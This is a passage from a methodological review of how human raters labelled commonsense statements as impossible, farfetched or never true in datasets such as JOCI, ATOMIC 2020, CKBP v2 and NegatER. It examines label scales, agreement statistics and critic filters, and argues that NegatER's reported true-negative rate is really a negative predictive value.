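A very likely event is also technically possible, so raters have to read "technically possible" as "no more than technically possible". The examples suggest that they did. Because the scale has no "unlikely" label, a rater who thinks a hypothesis has a one-in-twenty chance will probably choose "technically possible", the same label used for events that would take a freak accident. "Impossible" is the only label that means the hypothesis could not be true.

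The labels record likelihood, which is different from a rater's confidence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coin flip. A rater can be entirely confident that "that flip comes up heads" is plausible, but this doesn't mean that the coin did come up heads.

An "impossible" hypothesis is impossible only in its context. If the context describes a woman lying on a beach, "the woman is in her living room" is impossible, but it is true of many other women. A researcher therefore can't use JOCI's "impossible" hypotheses as a list of false general statements.

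### "During or shortly after"

Raters chose a label from a drop-down list to complete a sentence saying how likely the hypothesis was to be true "during or shortly after" the context. Zhang and colleagues restricted the question to this period because most sentences would otherwise be technically plausible "in some imaginary world".

A university could quite plausibly be dismantled over several centuries, but this is extremely improbable around the time of one soccer match. All three raters still chose "technically possible", so the time limit makes such events less likely but doesn't necessarily make raters willing to call them impossible.

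This is still a large improvement on KNEXT's "may" statements, because a JOCI hypothesis has only a short period in which to come true. But the instructions don't limit where it can come true. Somebody somewhere is always looking for a heater, so "a person looks for a heater" is certain if read literally. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 suggest that the raters took "a person" to mean someone in the scene.

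The time limit makes less difference to hypotheses that break a law of nature or put something in the wrong category. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, friends decide to swim in the ocean, and the hypothesis is that the ocean is carbonated. Allowing more time would not make this any more possible. Even with the limit, a rater who is willing to imagine a different world can still avoid "impossible".

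People also disagree about which phrases are impossible and which are nonsense. In *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), 149 participants sorted phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. The phrases included baking a cake inside a freezer, which was meant to be impossible, and baking one inside a sigh, which was meant to be nonsense. Participants called the impossible phrases impossible 63% of the time, nonsense 24% of the time and improbable 12% of the time. When another 50 people rated likelihood from 0 to 100, the impossible phrases averaged 5.0 and the nonsense phrases 4.2, a difference too small to separate the two groups of phrases.

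JOCI's raters could tick a box for hypotheses that did not make sense, which Zhang and colleagues defined as incomplete or ungrammatical sentences. "People are made of the denim" is grammatical, so by that definition it belongs under "impossible", although many people would call it nonsense. The same goes for "a camera is using an object", which three raters also called impossible. "Impossible" therefore covers absurd hypotheses as well as sensible but false ones. If JOCI's raters used the box as freely as the participants in *Shades of Zero* used "nonsense", they discarded many hypotheses that others would have called impossible.

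Van Durme and other colleagues later tried a slider in place of the five labels (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019, *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*). It had 10,000 steps, with finer gradations near 0 and 1, so that raters could distinguish between degrees of near-impossibility. Raters gave "the car is going fast" a probability of about 0.0000003 for a race car sitting in the pits, and "the table is neat and clean" about 0.0005 for a couple at a cluttered table. The second figure is more than a thousand times the first, but each comes from only two or three people moving a slider whose positions a formula converted into probabilities. It would take repeated ratings to show that people can reliably make such a distinction.

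Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, found a further problem with this slider, which ran from "impossible" to "very likely", like JOCI's scale. Many hypotheses that the context neither supports nor rules out scored near 0. Given a singer performing on stage, the hypothesis "a singer is on American Idol" scored 0.01, although four of its five SNLI annotators had marked it neutral. Some raters had apparently used the "impossible" end for claims they merely had no reason to believe. This mistake is probably less likely with JOCI's named labels, since a rater would have to select the word "impossible".

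### Three ratings and their median

Zhang and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 50,832 examples. Each example cost about two cents and took about 21 seconds. Workers marked about 25% of the hypotheses as not making sense, and Zhang and colleagues removed these, which left 39,093 pairs. Any percentage of "impossible" labels in JOCI is therefore a share of the remaining hypotheses, not of everything the programs generated.

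The gold label is the median rating. For the broken water heater, the ratings in order are 3, 4 and 4, so the label is 4, "likely". With three ratings, the median is "impossible" exactly when at least two raters choose "impossible". Ratings of 1, 1 and 1 therefore give the same label as 1, 1 and 5, where the third rater thought the hypothesis very likely. The released data file gives the final label but not the individual ratings, so its users cannot tell these cases apart or recalculate the agreement.

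Zhang and colleagues selected raters using quadratically weighted kappa, which on a five-point scale penalizes a disagreement by the squared number of steps between the two labels, divided by 16. If one rater chooses "impossible" and another "technically possible", the penalty is 1/16. If the second rater chooses "very likely", it is 1. This weighting is reasonable for a study of likelihood in general, but the boundary between "impossible" and "technically possible" matters most to someone looking for false statements.

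### How the source of a hypothesis affects its label

Zhang and colleagues had raters judge the generated hypotheses and about 6,000 that people had written for other datasets. The labels varied widely by source.

| Source of the hypotheses | Labels they received |
|---|---|
| Category statements from WordNet | Mostly "impossible" or "very likely" |
| Distinctive or frequent templates | Many more in the middle of the scale |
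| Neural network given a whole caption | More "very likely" than when given one word |
| Contradictions written for SNLI | Mostly "impossible" or "technically possible" |
| Next sentences of ROCStories | A large proportion "plausible" |
| Outcomes written for COPA | Mostly "plausible" or "likely", almost none "impossible" |

Ratings of category statements have two peaks because a thing usually either belongs to a category or doesn't. COPA, by contrast, pairs outcomes that could both happen. With the same raters and instructions, a team could raise the share of "impossible" labels in a corpus like JOCI by generating more category statements. The share therefore depends on the mix of hypotheses at least as much as on the raters' willingness to call something impossible.

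Each COPA pair already had one outcome marked as more plausible, so the pairs also provide a check on JOCI's ratings. JOCI's raters gave that outcome the higher label in 419 of 500 pairs, the same label in 72 and a lower one in only 9. They could clearly rank hypotheses by plausibility. But they called only 12 of COPA's 500 wrong answers impossible. A wrong answer in a test of plausibility usually could well have happened, so it can't serve as a known negative.

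By contrast, raters often called the story sentences no more than plausible, even though each one is true within its story. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since a story made up only of very likely sentences would be boring. The raters were not wrong, because they had seen only the opening sentence. But they would presumably have given the same label to many plausible events that did not happen in the story, so the label gives little information about which events took place.

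SNLI's contradictions come closest to a set of claims known to be false, since workers wrote them specifically to conflict with a caption, but they are not entirely reliable. One caption describes bike riders in a parade with onlookers nearby, and the supposed contradiction is "people are sitting and watching a parade". JOCI's raters called it plausible, and they seem to have been right, because the onlookers could well be sitting. Counting that label as a failure to recognise a false claim would penalise the raters for the writer's error.

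### Selecting raters and pairs by agreement

Before the main round, Zhang and colleagues ran two pilots to find suitable workers. In the first, five workers rated each of 100 examples, and the team kept the examples on which all five agreed. In the second, workers rated ten of these, two for each label. Workers whose weighted kappa with other workers averaged at least 0.7 could join the pool, which grew to more than 150 people.

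A worker could reach a kappa of 0.7 without being able to recognise an impossible hypothesis. Suppose one worker gives all ten expected labels. A second swaps "impossible" with "technically possible" and "likely" with "very likely" every time, so they match only on the two "plausible" examples. Their average squared distance is 8/10, or 0.8. The average expected by chance, when both use each label twice, is 4. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80, which is above the threshold. The test would catch workers who click at random or read the scale backwards, but workers who pass may still disagree on what is impossible.

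Average kappa for the finished corpus was 0.54. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether this figure is weighted, which makes it hard to compare with the 0.7 threshold because, as James warns, agreement scores from different measures are not always comparable. If it is weighted and raters used all five labels equally often, two raters' labels were about 1.4 steps apart (root mean square). Some drop from 0.7 would not be surprising, since the pilot used only examples on which five people had already agreed, and with ten examples some workers will have passed by luck.

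The 0.54 is still the more useful of the two numbers, because Zhang and colleagues did not choose the raters by their answers in the main round. But it applies only to workers who had passed the test, and to hypotheses that remained after those marked as nonsense were removed. Untested workers rating everything the programs generated would probably agree less.

Zhang and colleagues also note that keeping only pairs with an average kappa above 0.6 leaves more than 20,000, about half the corpus. They call this threshold relatively strict, although content analysts would not draw even tentative conclusions from a coefficient of 0.6. The higher agreement results from the filtering, as it did when Gordon and colleagues filtered KNEXT's raters.

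Filtering also changes which hypotheses remain. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets* found that easy examples tend to have high agreement among annotators. In SNLI and a similar dataset, Nighojkar and colleagues found that "neutral" was the most common label where agreement was low and the least common where it was perfect. If JOCI follows the same pattern, a filter on agreement removes mostly hypotheses from the middle of the scale, which raises the share labelled "impossible". The "impossible" hypotheses that remain would be the obvious ones, so raters or programs tested on them would look better at recognising falsehoods than they are.

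The ten examples that Zhang and colleagues print with their ratings come from this filtered half. No rating is more than one step from the median, and raters were unanimous on both "impossible" examples, so the ten examples show closer agreement than the corpus as a whole.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the labels on new raters. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including JOCI, and collected 50 ratings per pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They merged JOCI's labels into three classes, one of them "impossible". The new majority matched the original label for 65% of the JOCI pairs, the lowest share among the five datasets, compared with 79% for SNLI. But their question set no time frame for the claim, so part of the mismatch may come from the wording rather than the raters.

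In about 20% of the pairs from all five datasets, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster, so the raters were divided, not merely imprecise. The median of three ratings can't represent this division. Suppose 60% of workers would call a hypothesis "impossible" and the other 40% "technically possible". Three workers picked at random would produce a gold label of "impossible" 65% of the time and "technically possible" 35% of the time, depending only on which workers were picked.

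## "Farfetched/never" and "invalid" as separate labels (ATOMIC 2020 and its successors)

JOCI's raters could tick a box for hypotheses that made no sense, and Zhang and colleagues removed those hypotheses before counting the labels. ATOMIC 2020, a collection of 1.33 million commonsense triples from the Allen Institute for AI, kept such statements in the count. Its raters could mark a triple "farfetched/never" if it was false and "invalid" if it made no sense. The separate labels help anyone looking for false statements, but the main published figures add the two together.

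### How COMET completes a triple

Most triples in ATOMIC 2020 are if-then statements about everyday events, covering why people do things, what they need first and what happens next. Here is one about what could prevent an event:

- Head: PersonX accepts PersonY's apology
- Relation: HinderedBy, which raters see as "can be hindered by"
- Tail: PersonY has not apologized

A person wrote this tail. COMET is a language model trained on such triples to generate tails. Given the same head and relation, one version generated "PersonX is too angry".

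Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, introduced the method. They took a model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further to maximize

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the words of the tail, and the words before xₜ include the head, the relation and the earlier part of the tail. The model therefore learns to imitate tails from the collection, and never sees a triple marked as false.

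Five raters judged, yes or no, whether each generated tail made a plausible triple. The answer was yes 77.5% of the time when the model wrote one tail for each head and relation, and 56.5% when it wrote ten. The figure was 86.2% for tails written by people.

A "no" does not show what was wrong with a claim. Bosselut and colleagues print sample output from a version of their model trained on ConceptNet, an older collection of general knowledge. An annotator accepted neither (finger, AtLocation, your finger), which makes no sense, nor (dust, AtLocation, fridge), which is true of the top of many fridges.

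### Four answers and an opt-out

*(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) let raters choose one of four answers or decline to answer. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used the same options and printed the full instructions, which are slightly more detailed.

| Option | Meaning in Hwang and colleagues | Meaning in West and colleagues |
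|---|---|---|
| Always/often | Always or often true | Always or quite often true |
| Sometimes/likely | Sometimes or likely true | Sometimes true, true for some people, or likely true |
| Farfetched/never | False or farfetched at best | False, farfetched or unlikely to be true |
| Invalid | Invalid or makes no sense | Makes no sense ("what does this even mean?!") |
| Too unfamiliar to judge | Concepts too unfamiliar for a fair evaluation | Unfamiliar with one or both phrases |

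"Farfetched/never" covers unlikely statements as well as false ones, so it is broader than JOCI's "impossible" and the "never true" label used in the study of NegatER, a method for finding false commonsense statements.

Hwang and colleagues ran into this problem with unusual uses of objects. They had asked workers for uses that were creative but feasible, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Other workers then judged these uses under the phrase "used for", and accepted 82.3% of the object uses in ATOMIC 2020, compared with 96.3% of those in ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues explain that raters found some uses farfetched because they judged whether the statements were true or likely, not whether the uses were feasible. A popcorn bucket can serve as a hat, so rejecting that triple doesn't show that the use is impossible.

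The boundary of "invalid" is also unclear. The instructions tell raters to forgive bad spelling and grammar, but to choose "invalid" if they understand the words and the statement as a whole makes little sense. Careful raters could therefore disagree about how to label a statement like JOCI's "people are made of the denim".

Some doubtful triples received neither label. According to the appendix of the preprint *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), raters opted out when a triple was too specialized, such as (klebsiella, part of, bacteria), or referred to a particular person, such as (singh, capable of, bring key). They also opted out of triples they might otherwise have rejected, including (dandelion, used for, love).

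### From four answers to "accept" or "reject"

Hwang and colleagues recruited 173 workers through a test of six triples. To qualify, workers had to answer all six acceptably, or five if they could reasonably justify their answer to the sixth. Three workers then judged each triple. Hwang and colleagues counted the first two answers as "accept" and the next two as "reject", and took the majority verdict. The workers rated 3,000 triples from each collection and 5,000 completions from each model.

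| Source of the triples | Accept | Reject | No judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| TransOMCS, extracted from web text by a program | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |
| COMET, built on the language model BART | 84.5% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3, given five examples per relation | 73.0% | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT2-XL, given no examples | 36.6% | 62.5% | 0.9% |

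The three models in the lower half completed heads and relations from ATOMIC 2020.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 overall. Hwang and colleagues do not say whether they calculated it from the original answers or the merged ones. If it includes TransOMCS, whose verdicts were split almost evenly, kappa for ATOMIC 2020 alone may well have been lower, because nearly all of the ATOMIC 2020 triples fell under "accept" and such an imbalance tends to lower kappa (the prevalence effect).

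Three rejected triples can have entirely different faults:

| Triple | Fault | Label that best fits the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bucket, used for, wearing as a hat | Unusual, but possible | Farfetched/never |
| X cannot find his shirt, as a result, X is wearing a shirt | The tail conflicts with the head | Farfetched/never |
| Finger, located at, your finger | No clear meaning | Invalid |

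After the merger, all three count only as rejects. The majority vote can reject a triple when no single answer has a majority. If one rater chooses "sometimes/likely", one "farfetched/never" and one "invalid", the triple is rejected by two votes to one, although the two raters who rejected it disagreed about whether it meant anything.

The preprint's appendix breaks down the original answers by collection. For TransOMCS, the most common answers were "sometimes/likely" and "invalid", so its 53.4% rejection rate largely reflects malformed output rather than false statements.

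The rejection rate for GPT2-XL probably has a similar explanation. Raters found only 1.3% (about five) of its 378 completions for HinderedBy plausible, compared with 85% for COMET built on BART. GPT2-XL had not been trained on triples, and it more likely continued the sentence without naming a hindrance than named a wrong one nearly every time.

### GPT-3's triples compared with human-written ones

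West and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could replace the people who write such collections. They had GPT-3 generate 165,000 events and then ten tails for each event under each of seven relations. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.46 million triples, about ten times as many as ATOMIC 2020 has for those relations.

Three raters judged each of 3,000 GPT-3 triples and 1,000 human-written triples from ATOMIC 2020. They accepted 78.5% of the GPT-3 triples and 86.8% of the human-written ones.

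The second figure is lower than the 91.3% that Hwang and colleagues reported for the same collection, mostly because of the choice of relations. Their acceptance rates for these seven relations average about 88%, weighted by the number of triples in each. Their rates ranged from 80.8% for xEffect, which raters see as "as a result, PersonX will", to 96.9% for HinderedBy, which raters see as "can be hindered by". A statement with "can" is easier to accept than one with "will", just as KNEXT's "may" made its statements hard to reject.

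West and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.408 and an "accuracy agreement" of 90.5%. The two figures are consistent if 90.5% is the share of single ratings that match the majority of three. All three raters would then have agreed on about 71.5% of the triples, and pairs of raters would have matched 81% of the time. About 80% of the verdicts were "accept", so chance agreement is about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which gives a kappa of 0.41. The 90.5% is unlikely to be the share of pairs that matched, because the kappa would then be 0.70.

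On this reading, raters agreed much less about which triples were bad. When one rater did not accept a triple, a second rater accepted it about half the time.

### Ratings as training labels

West and colleagues then trained a filter, which they call a critic. They collected ratings for 10,000 random GPT-3 triples, with one rater per triple, and used 8,000 of them to train a classifier to predict whether a rater would accept a triple. They counted any rating that didn't accept the triple as "not accepted", including "too unfamiliar to judge".

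A classifier can learn from noisy labels when it has thousands of them, and this one did, even if a second rater would confirm only about half of the negative labels it was trained on. The strictest filter raised the acceptance rate from 78.5% to 96.4%, nearly ten points above the rate for human-written triples. Raters also accepted 87.5% of the tails from a model trained on the strictly filtered triples, compared with 78.4% for one trained on the unfiltered set.

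An acceptance rate describes only the triples that a filter keeps, but West and colleagues also report the size of each filtered set, so we can estimate what the filter discarded. Before filtering, 78.5% of the 6.46 million triples were acceptable, or about 5.07 million. The strictest filter kept 2.5 million triples, of which 96.4%, or about 2.41 million, were acceptable. It therefore discarded about 2.66 million acceptable triples.

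| | Mildest filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Triples kept | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Acceptance rate of kept triples | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| Triples discarded | 1.4 million | 4.0 million |
| Acceptable share of discarded triples | about 41% | about 67% |
| Share of all rejectable triples discarded | about 60% | about 94% |

About two thirds of the triples the strictest filter discarded were acceptable. This does no harm if the aim is a clean collection and GPT-3 can cheaply write more, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who used the discarded triples as examples of false statements.

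The 94% is the share of rater-rejected triples that the filter discards, not a true-negative rate for false triples. If 200 of every 1,000 triples that raters would reject are false and the other 800 are malformed or merely unlikely, a filter that discards 944 of the 1,000 lets 56 through. With the same 96.4% acceptance rate, it could have discarded anywhere from 72% of the false triples (144 of 200, if all 56 are false) to 100% (if none are).

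These figures also do not include false triples that raters accept. If most people share a misconception, the critic learns to keep triples that state it, and the acceptance rate counts each one as a success.

West and colleagues examined what kind of fault the critic detects. They describe "logical misalignments", such as X wearing a shirt that is missing, and "awkward phrasings", where the head or tail is odd by itself. They then trained versions of the critic that received only part of each triple and measured average precision, which is high when a critic ranks accepted triples above the others.

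| What the critic could use | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 79.3 |
| The tail only | 81.9 |
| The head only | 86.2 |
| Head and tail, but not how they fit together | 87.1 |
| The whole triple | 94.0 |

A head such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath" makes no claim about causes or effects, so a critic given only heads cannot check whether the triple is true. That critic still achieved nearly half of the full critic's improvement over random ranking. The rest of the table shows that the full critic also uses the connection between head and tail, which a critic must use to detect a false claim. But the test set had only the merged labels, so the results don't show how many false triples the full critic missed.

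### "Invalid" as the lowest score (NovaCOMET)

*NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed relations with questions in ordinary language. Each record has a context, a question and an answer. For example, the context might be that a robber steals from a bank, the question what the bank teller feels, and the answer that the teller is probably scared. The team collected 20,000 plausibility ratings, one per record. Of these, 16,000 were for new records written by OpenAI's language models and the rest for triples from ATOMIC 2020 and the GPT-3 collection.

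They scored "always/often" as 3, "sometimes/likely" as 2, "farfetched/never" as 1 and "invalid" as 0, and counted scores of 2 and 3 as plausible. This puts truth and meaningfulness on one scale. The first three labels have an order, but a meaningless statement is not less true than a false one. The average score would fall if raters changed a triple's label from "farfetched/never" to "invalid", even though they did not judge it more false.

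In a separate check, three raters judged 200 records, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.317. The questions may be part of the reason agreement wasn't higher. Some of the most common in the collection are "What time is it?" and "What is the weather like?", asked about invented scenes. If the context is only that PersonX crosses the road, no fact settles whether it is sunny. Raters can judge whether an answer is plausible, but "farfetched/never" can't mean that the answer is false.

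The team again used the ratings to train a critic, this time one that predicts the score. In one approach, they kept only records with at least a 0.99 probability of scoring 2 or 3, which left more than half of the collection. In the other, they kept everything, added the predicted score to each record during training, and then asked the finished model for answers with a score of 2 or 3.

Neither method made much difference on prompts from ATOMIC 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave 0.847 to the model trained on everything, 0.848 to the model trained on filtered records, and 0.861 to the model asked for a score of 2. With 100 examples per model, differences this small could easily be chance.

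### Expert labels and harder negatives (CKBP v2)

The quality of a test set's labels limits what it can show about a critic. *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021) provided a large test set, known as CKBP v1. The paper linked four commonsense collections to ASER, a graph of events and states that a program had extracted from text. The task is to decide which candidate triples from the combined graph are plausible commonsense.

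*CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) reports serious faults in the first version. The crowdsourced labels contained many mistakes, especially for subtle relations such as xIntent (what someone intended), which raters often confused with a consequence of the event. The entries for three broad relations were mostly broken sentences. The first team had also sampled candidates at random from a noisy graph, so few were plausible.

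The second version dropped the three broad relations and replaced the crowd workers with four graduate researchers who had worked on commonsense collections for at least a year. Two of them labelled each of about 5,000 triples. Half of the triples came from the first version, and the other half were ASER triples that a trained model had scored at least 0.9 for plausibility.

The experts rejected about 76% of the triples chosen this way. A typical model would accept these negatives, which makes the test harder. They resemble the errors a machine makes, unlike random pairings of heads and tails, which can be obviously absurd.

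However, the negatives are even less clearly false than those in ATOMIC 2020. The experts had three options: "Always/Often" (1), "Sometimes" (0.5), and a single "Rarely/Never/Ambiguous/Invalid" (0). Hwang and colleagues merged their labels after collecting them, so they could still count the "farfetched/never" answers separately, but the CKBP form did not record that distinction.

A triple counted as plausible only if one expert gave it 1 and the other gave it at least 0.5. About 22% of the triples did. The rest were labelled "implausible", including any that both experts had marked "Sometimes". Hwang and colleagues' rule would have accepted a triple with two "Sometimes" ratings.

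Fang and colleagues calculated the reported agreement of 90.55% after the experts had met to resolve cases where one had given 1 and the other 0, so it doesn't measure how often they agreed independently. The benchmark's score for human performance has a related problem, because it compares each expert's labels with final labels derived from those same experts. The experts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall for plausible triples, was 91.5, and the best model's was 52.1. Some of that gap comes from the rule for combining the experts' ratings, because their own ratings determine the final labels and a model has to predict them. For example, a model is marked wrong if it labels a triple plausible when both experts called it "Sometimes".

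## "Never true" reported as a true-negative rate (NegatER, 2021)

The experts who labelled CKBP v2 had a single answer for false, unclear and meaningless triples. In *NegatER*, which presents a method for generating false commonsense statements, Safavi, Zhu and Koutra (2021) had raters judge grammar separately from truth and choose among four degrees of truth. They reported the percentage of each method's statements that raters marked "never true" as its true-negative rate. That percentage is not the same as a true-negative rate, and some of the statements counted in it were ungrammatical or merely unusual.

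### Why researchers wanted machine-made falsehoods

A program that learns to tell true triples from false ones needs examples of both, but commonsense collections contain almost only true statements. *Generating Negative Commonsense Knowledge* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) reports that about 3% of a standard ConceptNet benchmark consists of explicit negatives, all of them for a few relations such as NotDesires. Researchers usually make negatives by replacing the head, relation or tail of a true triple with a random one and labelling the result false.

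Many of the resulting triples can be recognized as false without any knowledge of the world. An annotator found that about 40 in a sample of 100 had the wrong part of speech in the head or tail. One was (clarinet, HasSubevent, orchestra), although a clarinet is not an event. A classifier built on the language model BERT was right on 95.4% of the benchmark, while a native English speaker who judged 100 triples was right on 95%. Safavi and Koutra concluded that the test was too easy, because many of the false triples could be identified by grammar alone and about half of the true ones had a near-duplicate in the training data.

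NegatER aims for false statements that look almost right. Given the true statement "a horse is an expensive pet", the false statement "a goldfish is an expensive pet" is a much better test than "a clarinet has an orchestra as a subevent". With such near-miss statements in the benchmark, the classifier's accuracy fell to 78.6% and the human's to 86%.

Some of the human's errors may have been errors in the labels. An annotator judged about 14% of a sample of the new "false" statements to be true. These statements made up half of the test, so even if every statement labeled true was true, a perfect judge would have disagreed with about 7% of all the labels, which is half of the human's 14% error rate.

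### How NegatER ranks its candidates

NegatER starts from a true triple and replaces the head with phrases that BERT represents similarly, then does the same for the tail. It keeps a replacement only if the phrase appears in ConceptNet in the same position of the same relation, which removes many ungrammatical combinations.

The method then ranks the remaining candidates with a classifier trained on true triples and random false ones. In the version called gradient ranking, it temporarily labels a candidate x as true and calculates how strongly the classifier's parameters would have to change to accept that label:

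M(x) = ‖∂L/∂Θ‖, with L = −log σ(z)

Here z is the classifier's score for the candidate, σ(z) is that score converted to a probability of being true, and Θ stands for the parameters. Working out the derivative gives

M(x) = (1 − σ(z)) · ‖∂z/∂Θ‖

The term 1 − σ(z) is large when the classifier scores the candidate as false. The other term measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the parameters, and it can be large even for a candidate scored as fairly plausible. A high rank therefore doesn't guarantee a low score, as Safavi and Koutra point out. Another version, threshold ranking, uses the cut-off score that separates true from false for each relation.

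Both versions of NegatER rank statements by what a classifier has learned, without checking any of them against the facts. Safavi and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee" a minimum true-negative rate, so they used human ratings to estimate the rate.

### The ratings

The raters judged 1,350 statements, 150 from each of nine methods. Three were versions of NegatER, with gradient ranking, threshold ranking and no ranking. The others included random substitution, antonym substitution, and COMET, a model that completes triples.

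Four annotators fluent in English answered three questions about each statement:

- Does it follow the grammar rules for its relation? The options were "correct", "partially correct or unsure" and "incorrect", and the analysis merged the last two.
- How often does it hold true? The options were "always true", "mostly true", "sometimes true" and "never true".
- How consistent are the head and tail in topic, theme or goal? The four options ran from "not consistent at all" to "highly consistent". "Football" and "baseball" are highly consistent, while "football" and "cactus" are not.

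All four annotators judged 50 of the statements. If they divided the other 1,300 evenly, each judged 325 of them alone, so for most statements the published result depends on one person's answer.

| Method | Grammatical | Consistency (0 to 1) | "Never true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym substitution | 86.0% | 0.495 | 61.3% |
| NegatER, threshold ranking | 88.0% | 0.635 | 41.3% |
| NegatER, gradient ranking | 92.7% | 0.555 | 58.7% |
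| NegatER, no ranking | 92.0% | 0.592 | 56.0% |

Random substitution produced more "never true" statements, 74.7%, but only 48.7% of its output was grammatical. COMET's output was 40.7% "never true" and 58.0% grammatical. Safavi and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two measures, because a head and tail that belong together are more likely to make a true statement. For example, threshold ranking proposed (comfort someone, HasSubevent, talk with them) as a falsehood, but the raters called it highly consistent and mostly true.

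Safavi and colleagues conclude that gradient ranking manages the trade-off best. It has the best average rank over the three columns, 3.67, followed by NegatER with no ranking at 4.00. But gradient ranking came first on grammar with 139 grammatical statements out of 150, and no ranking came second with 138, so one more for the unranked version would have made the two average ranks equal.

The NegatER paper also reports that 58.7% of the gradient-ranked statements were "never true" and 62% were at least "somewhat consistent". As few as 31 of the 150 statements (21%) may have met both conditions.

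### A negative predictive value under another name

All nine methods were supposed to produce false statements, so the raters saw only statements that a method had proposed as false. If the raters were right, the share of a method's statements marked "never true" is its negative predictive value. The denominator of the true-negative rate is instead all the false statements that the method could have proposed, including those it did not propose.

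Suppose a method chooses from 10,000 candidates, of which 6,000 are false. It proposes 1,000, and 587 of them are false. The negative predictive value is 58.7%, but the true-negative rate is 587/6,000, or about 10%. If the method proposed 5,000 candidates and 2,935 were false, the negative predictive value would still be 58.7%, but the true-negative rate would be about 49%. To calculate the true-negative rate, a team would have to sample the candidates the method did not propose and find out how many were false.

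The true-negative rate is of little use for a generator with no fixed list of candidates. Safavi and Koutra note that there are far more possible false statements than true ones, and any method that proposes a limited number of them will miss nearly all. Someone who wants to train a classifier on the proposals needs to know what share of them are really false, which is the negative predictive value. Safavi and colleagues therefore measured roughly the right thing for their purpose but gave it a misleading name.

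A "true-negative rate" of 58.7% would normally mean that NegatER recognises 58.7% of the false statements it is given, and the ratings don't support that claim. The 2020 paper similarly described a rise in wrongly labelled negatives, from about 10% to about 14%, as an increase in the "false negative rate". That term normally means the share of true statements that a method marks false.

The study also included a ConceptNet test set with negative statements that people had entered. That set could have been used to calculate a real true-negative rate, but the human raters did not judge the output of the nine methods against it.

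The nine groups of 150 triples also included no control group of triples that ConceptNet already accepted as true. If raters had marked 10% of such triples "never true", readers would know that raters applied the label too readily. A control group would have required another 150 ratings.

### What raters could mean by "never true"

Safavi and colleagues call the lowest answer "not truthful at all" in the main text and "never true" in the raters' instructions, which define truthfulness as how often the rater believes the whole statement holds. A statement that describes the world poorly can still hold occasionally. For example, many people would say that "a zookeeper is in the jungle" describes zookeepers poorly, but it isn't "never true", because some zookeepers do visit the jungle.

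To judge how often a claim is true, a rater also needs something to count. For "lying makes you feel guilty", a rater can think of many lies and estimate how often guilt followed. For "shoes are used for protecting feet", it is less clear whether to count pairs of shoes, people or occasions. One example in the instructions, that gross domestic product is abbreviated to "CTBT", is simply wrong, and there is nothing to count.

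The instructions explain the labels through 19 worked examples, of which 13 are "never true", four are "always true" and two are "mostly true". "A school bus is yellow" is "mostly true" because not all school buses are yellow. None of the examples is "sometimes true", the label next to "never true", and the reported percentages depend on how the raters distinguished these two labels.

Some of the statements that the instructions give as examples of "never true" are sometimes true. One is (drink coffee, HasSubevent, "water may get into your nose"). The instructions explain that drinking coffee doesn't cause water to get into the nose. But the statement contains "may", the word that made KNEXT's output so hard to reject, and laughing in the middle of a sip can send liquid into the nose. Another example is that a bush is used for wrestling on, which is odd, but children sometimes do it. A rater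 who learned from these examples would use "never true" for things that are rare or irrelevant.

The published ratings suggest that raters did this. They marked (luggage trolley, UsedFor, moving rocks) "never true", although a luggage trolley would move rocks quite well. The same question arose in ATOMIC 2020 with the popcorn bucket that someone wore as a hat, but the label there was "farfetched/never", which covers unusual uses, unlike "never true".

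### The same method under an earlier question

The 2020 paper had also measured how many of NegatER's statements were false, but under a looser definition. A native English speaker labelled each statement true or false, with instructions to choose "false" unless the statement was usually or often true. The zookeeper in the jungle was one example of a false statement. Each "false" label also needed a reason, either bad grammar or bad facts.

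| | Random substitution | NegatER, gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: grammatical | about 60% | about 94.5% |
| 2020: "false" | about 90% | about 86% |
| 2021: grammatical | 48.7% | 92.7% |
| 2021: "never true" | 74.7% | 58.7% |

NegatER's share of grammatical statements hardly changed between the two studies, but its share of false ones fell by 27 points. The change in the question probably explains much of the drop. A statement that is occasionally true counts as false under the 2020 rule but as "sometimes true" on the 2021 scale. NegatER's 2020 output had many such statements, including ones that placed a muffin at a hot-dog stand, a rocket in a junkyard and a postmaster at the town hall. Differences in the raters and the sampled statements may also have contributed. *UnCommonSense* (2022) used a yes-or-no question and got a figure between the two, 74%.

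Both thresholds are defensible. ConceptNet accepts "a school bus is yellow" because it is usually true, so a classifier for ConceptNet might reasonably treat a statement that is only occasionally true as false. In that case, 58.7% understates NegatER's true-negative rate. If "never true" is taken literally, the figure may be too high because of the luggage trolley and similar statements.

### Ungrammatical statements counted as false

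Four of the worked examples in the 2021 instructions are ungrammatical:

- (paint your house, HasPrerequisite, purple)
- (pilot, HasProperty, land airplane)
- (relax, HasSubevent, vegetable)
- (tying your shoelace, UsedFor, smart)

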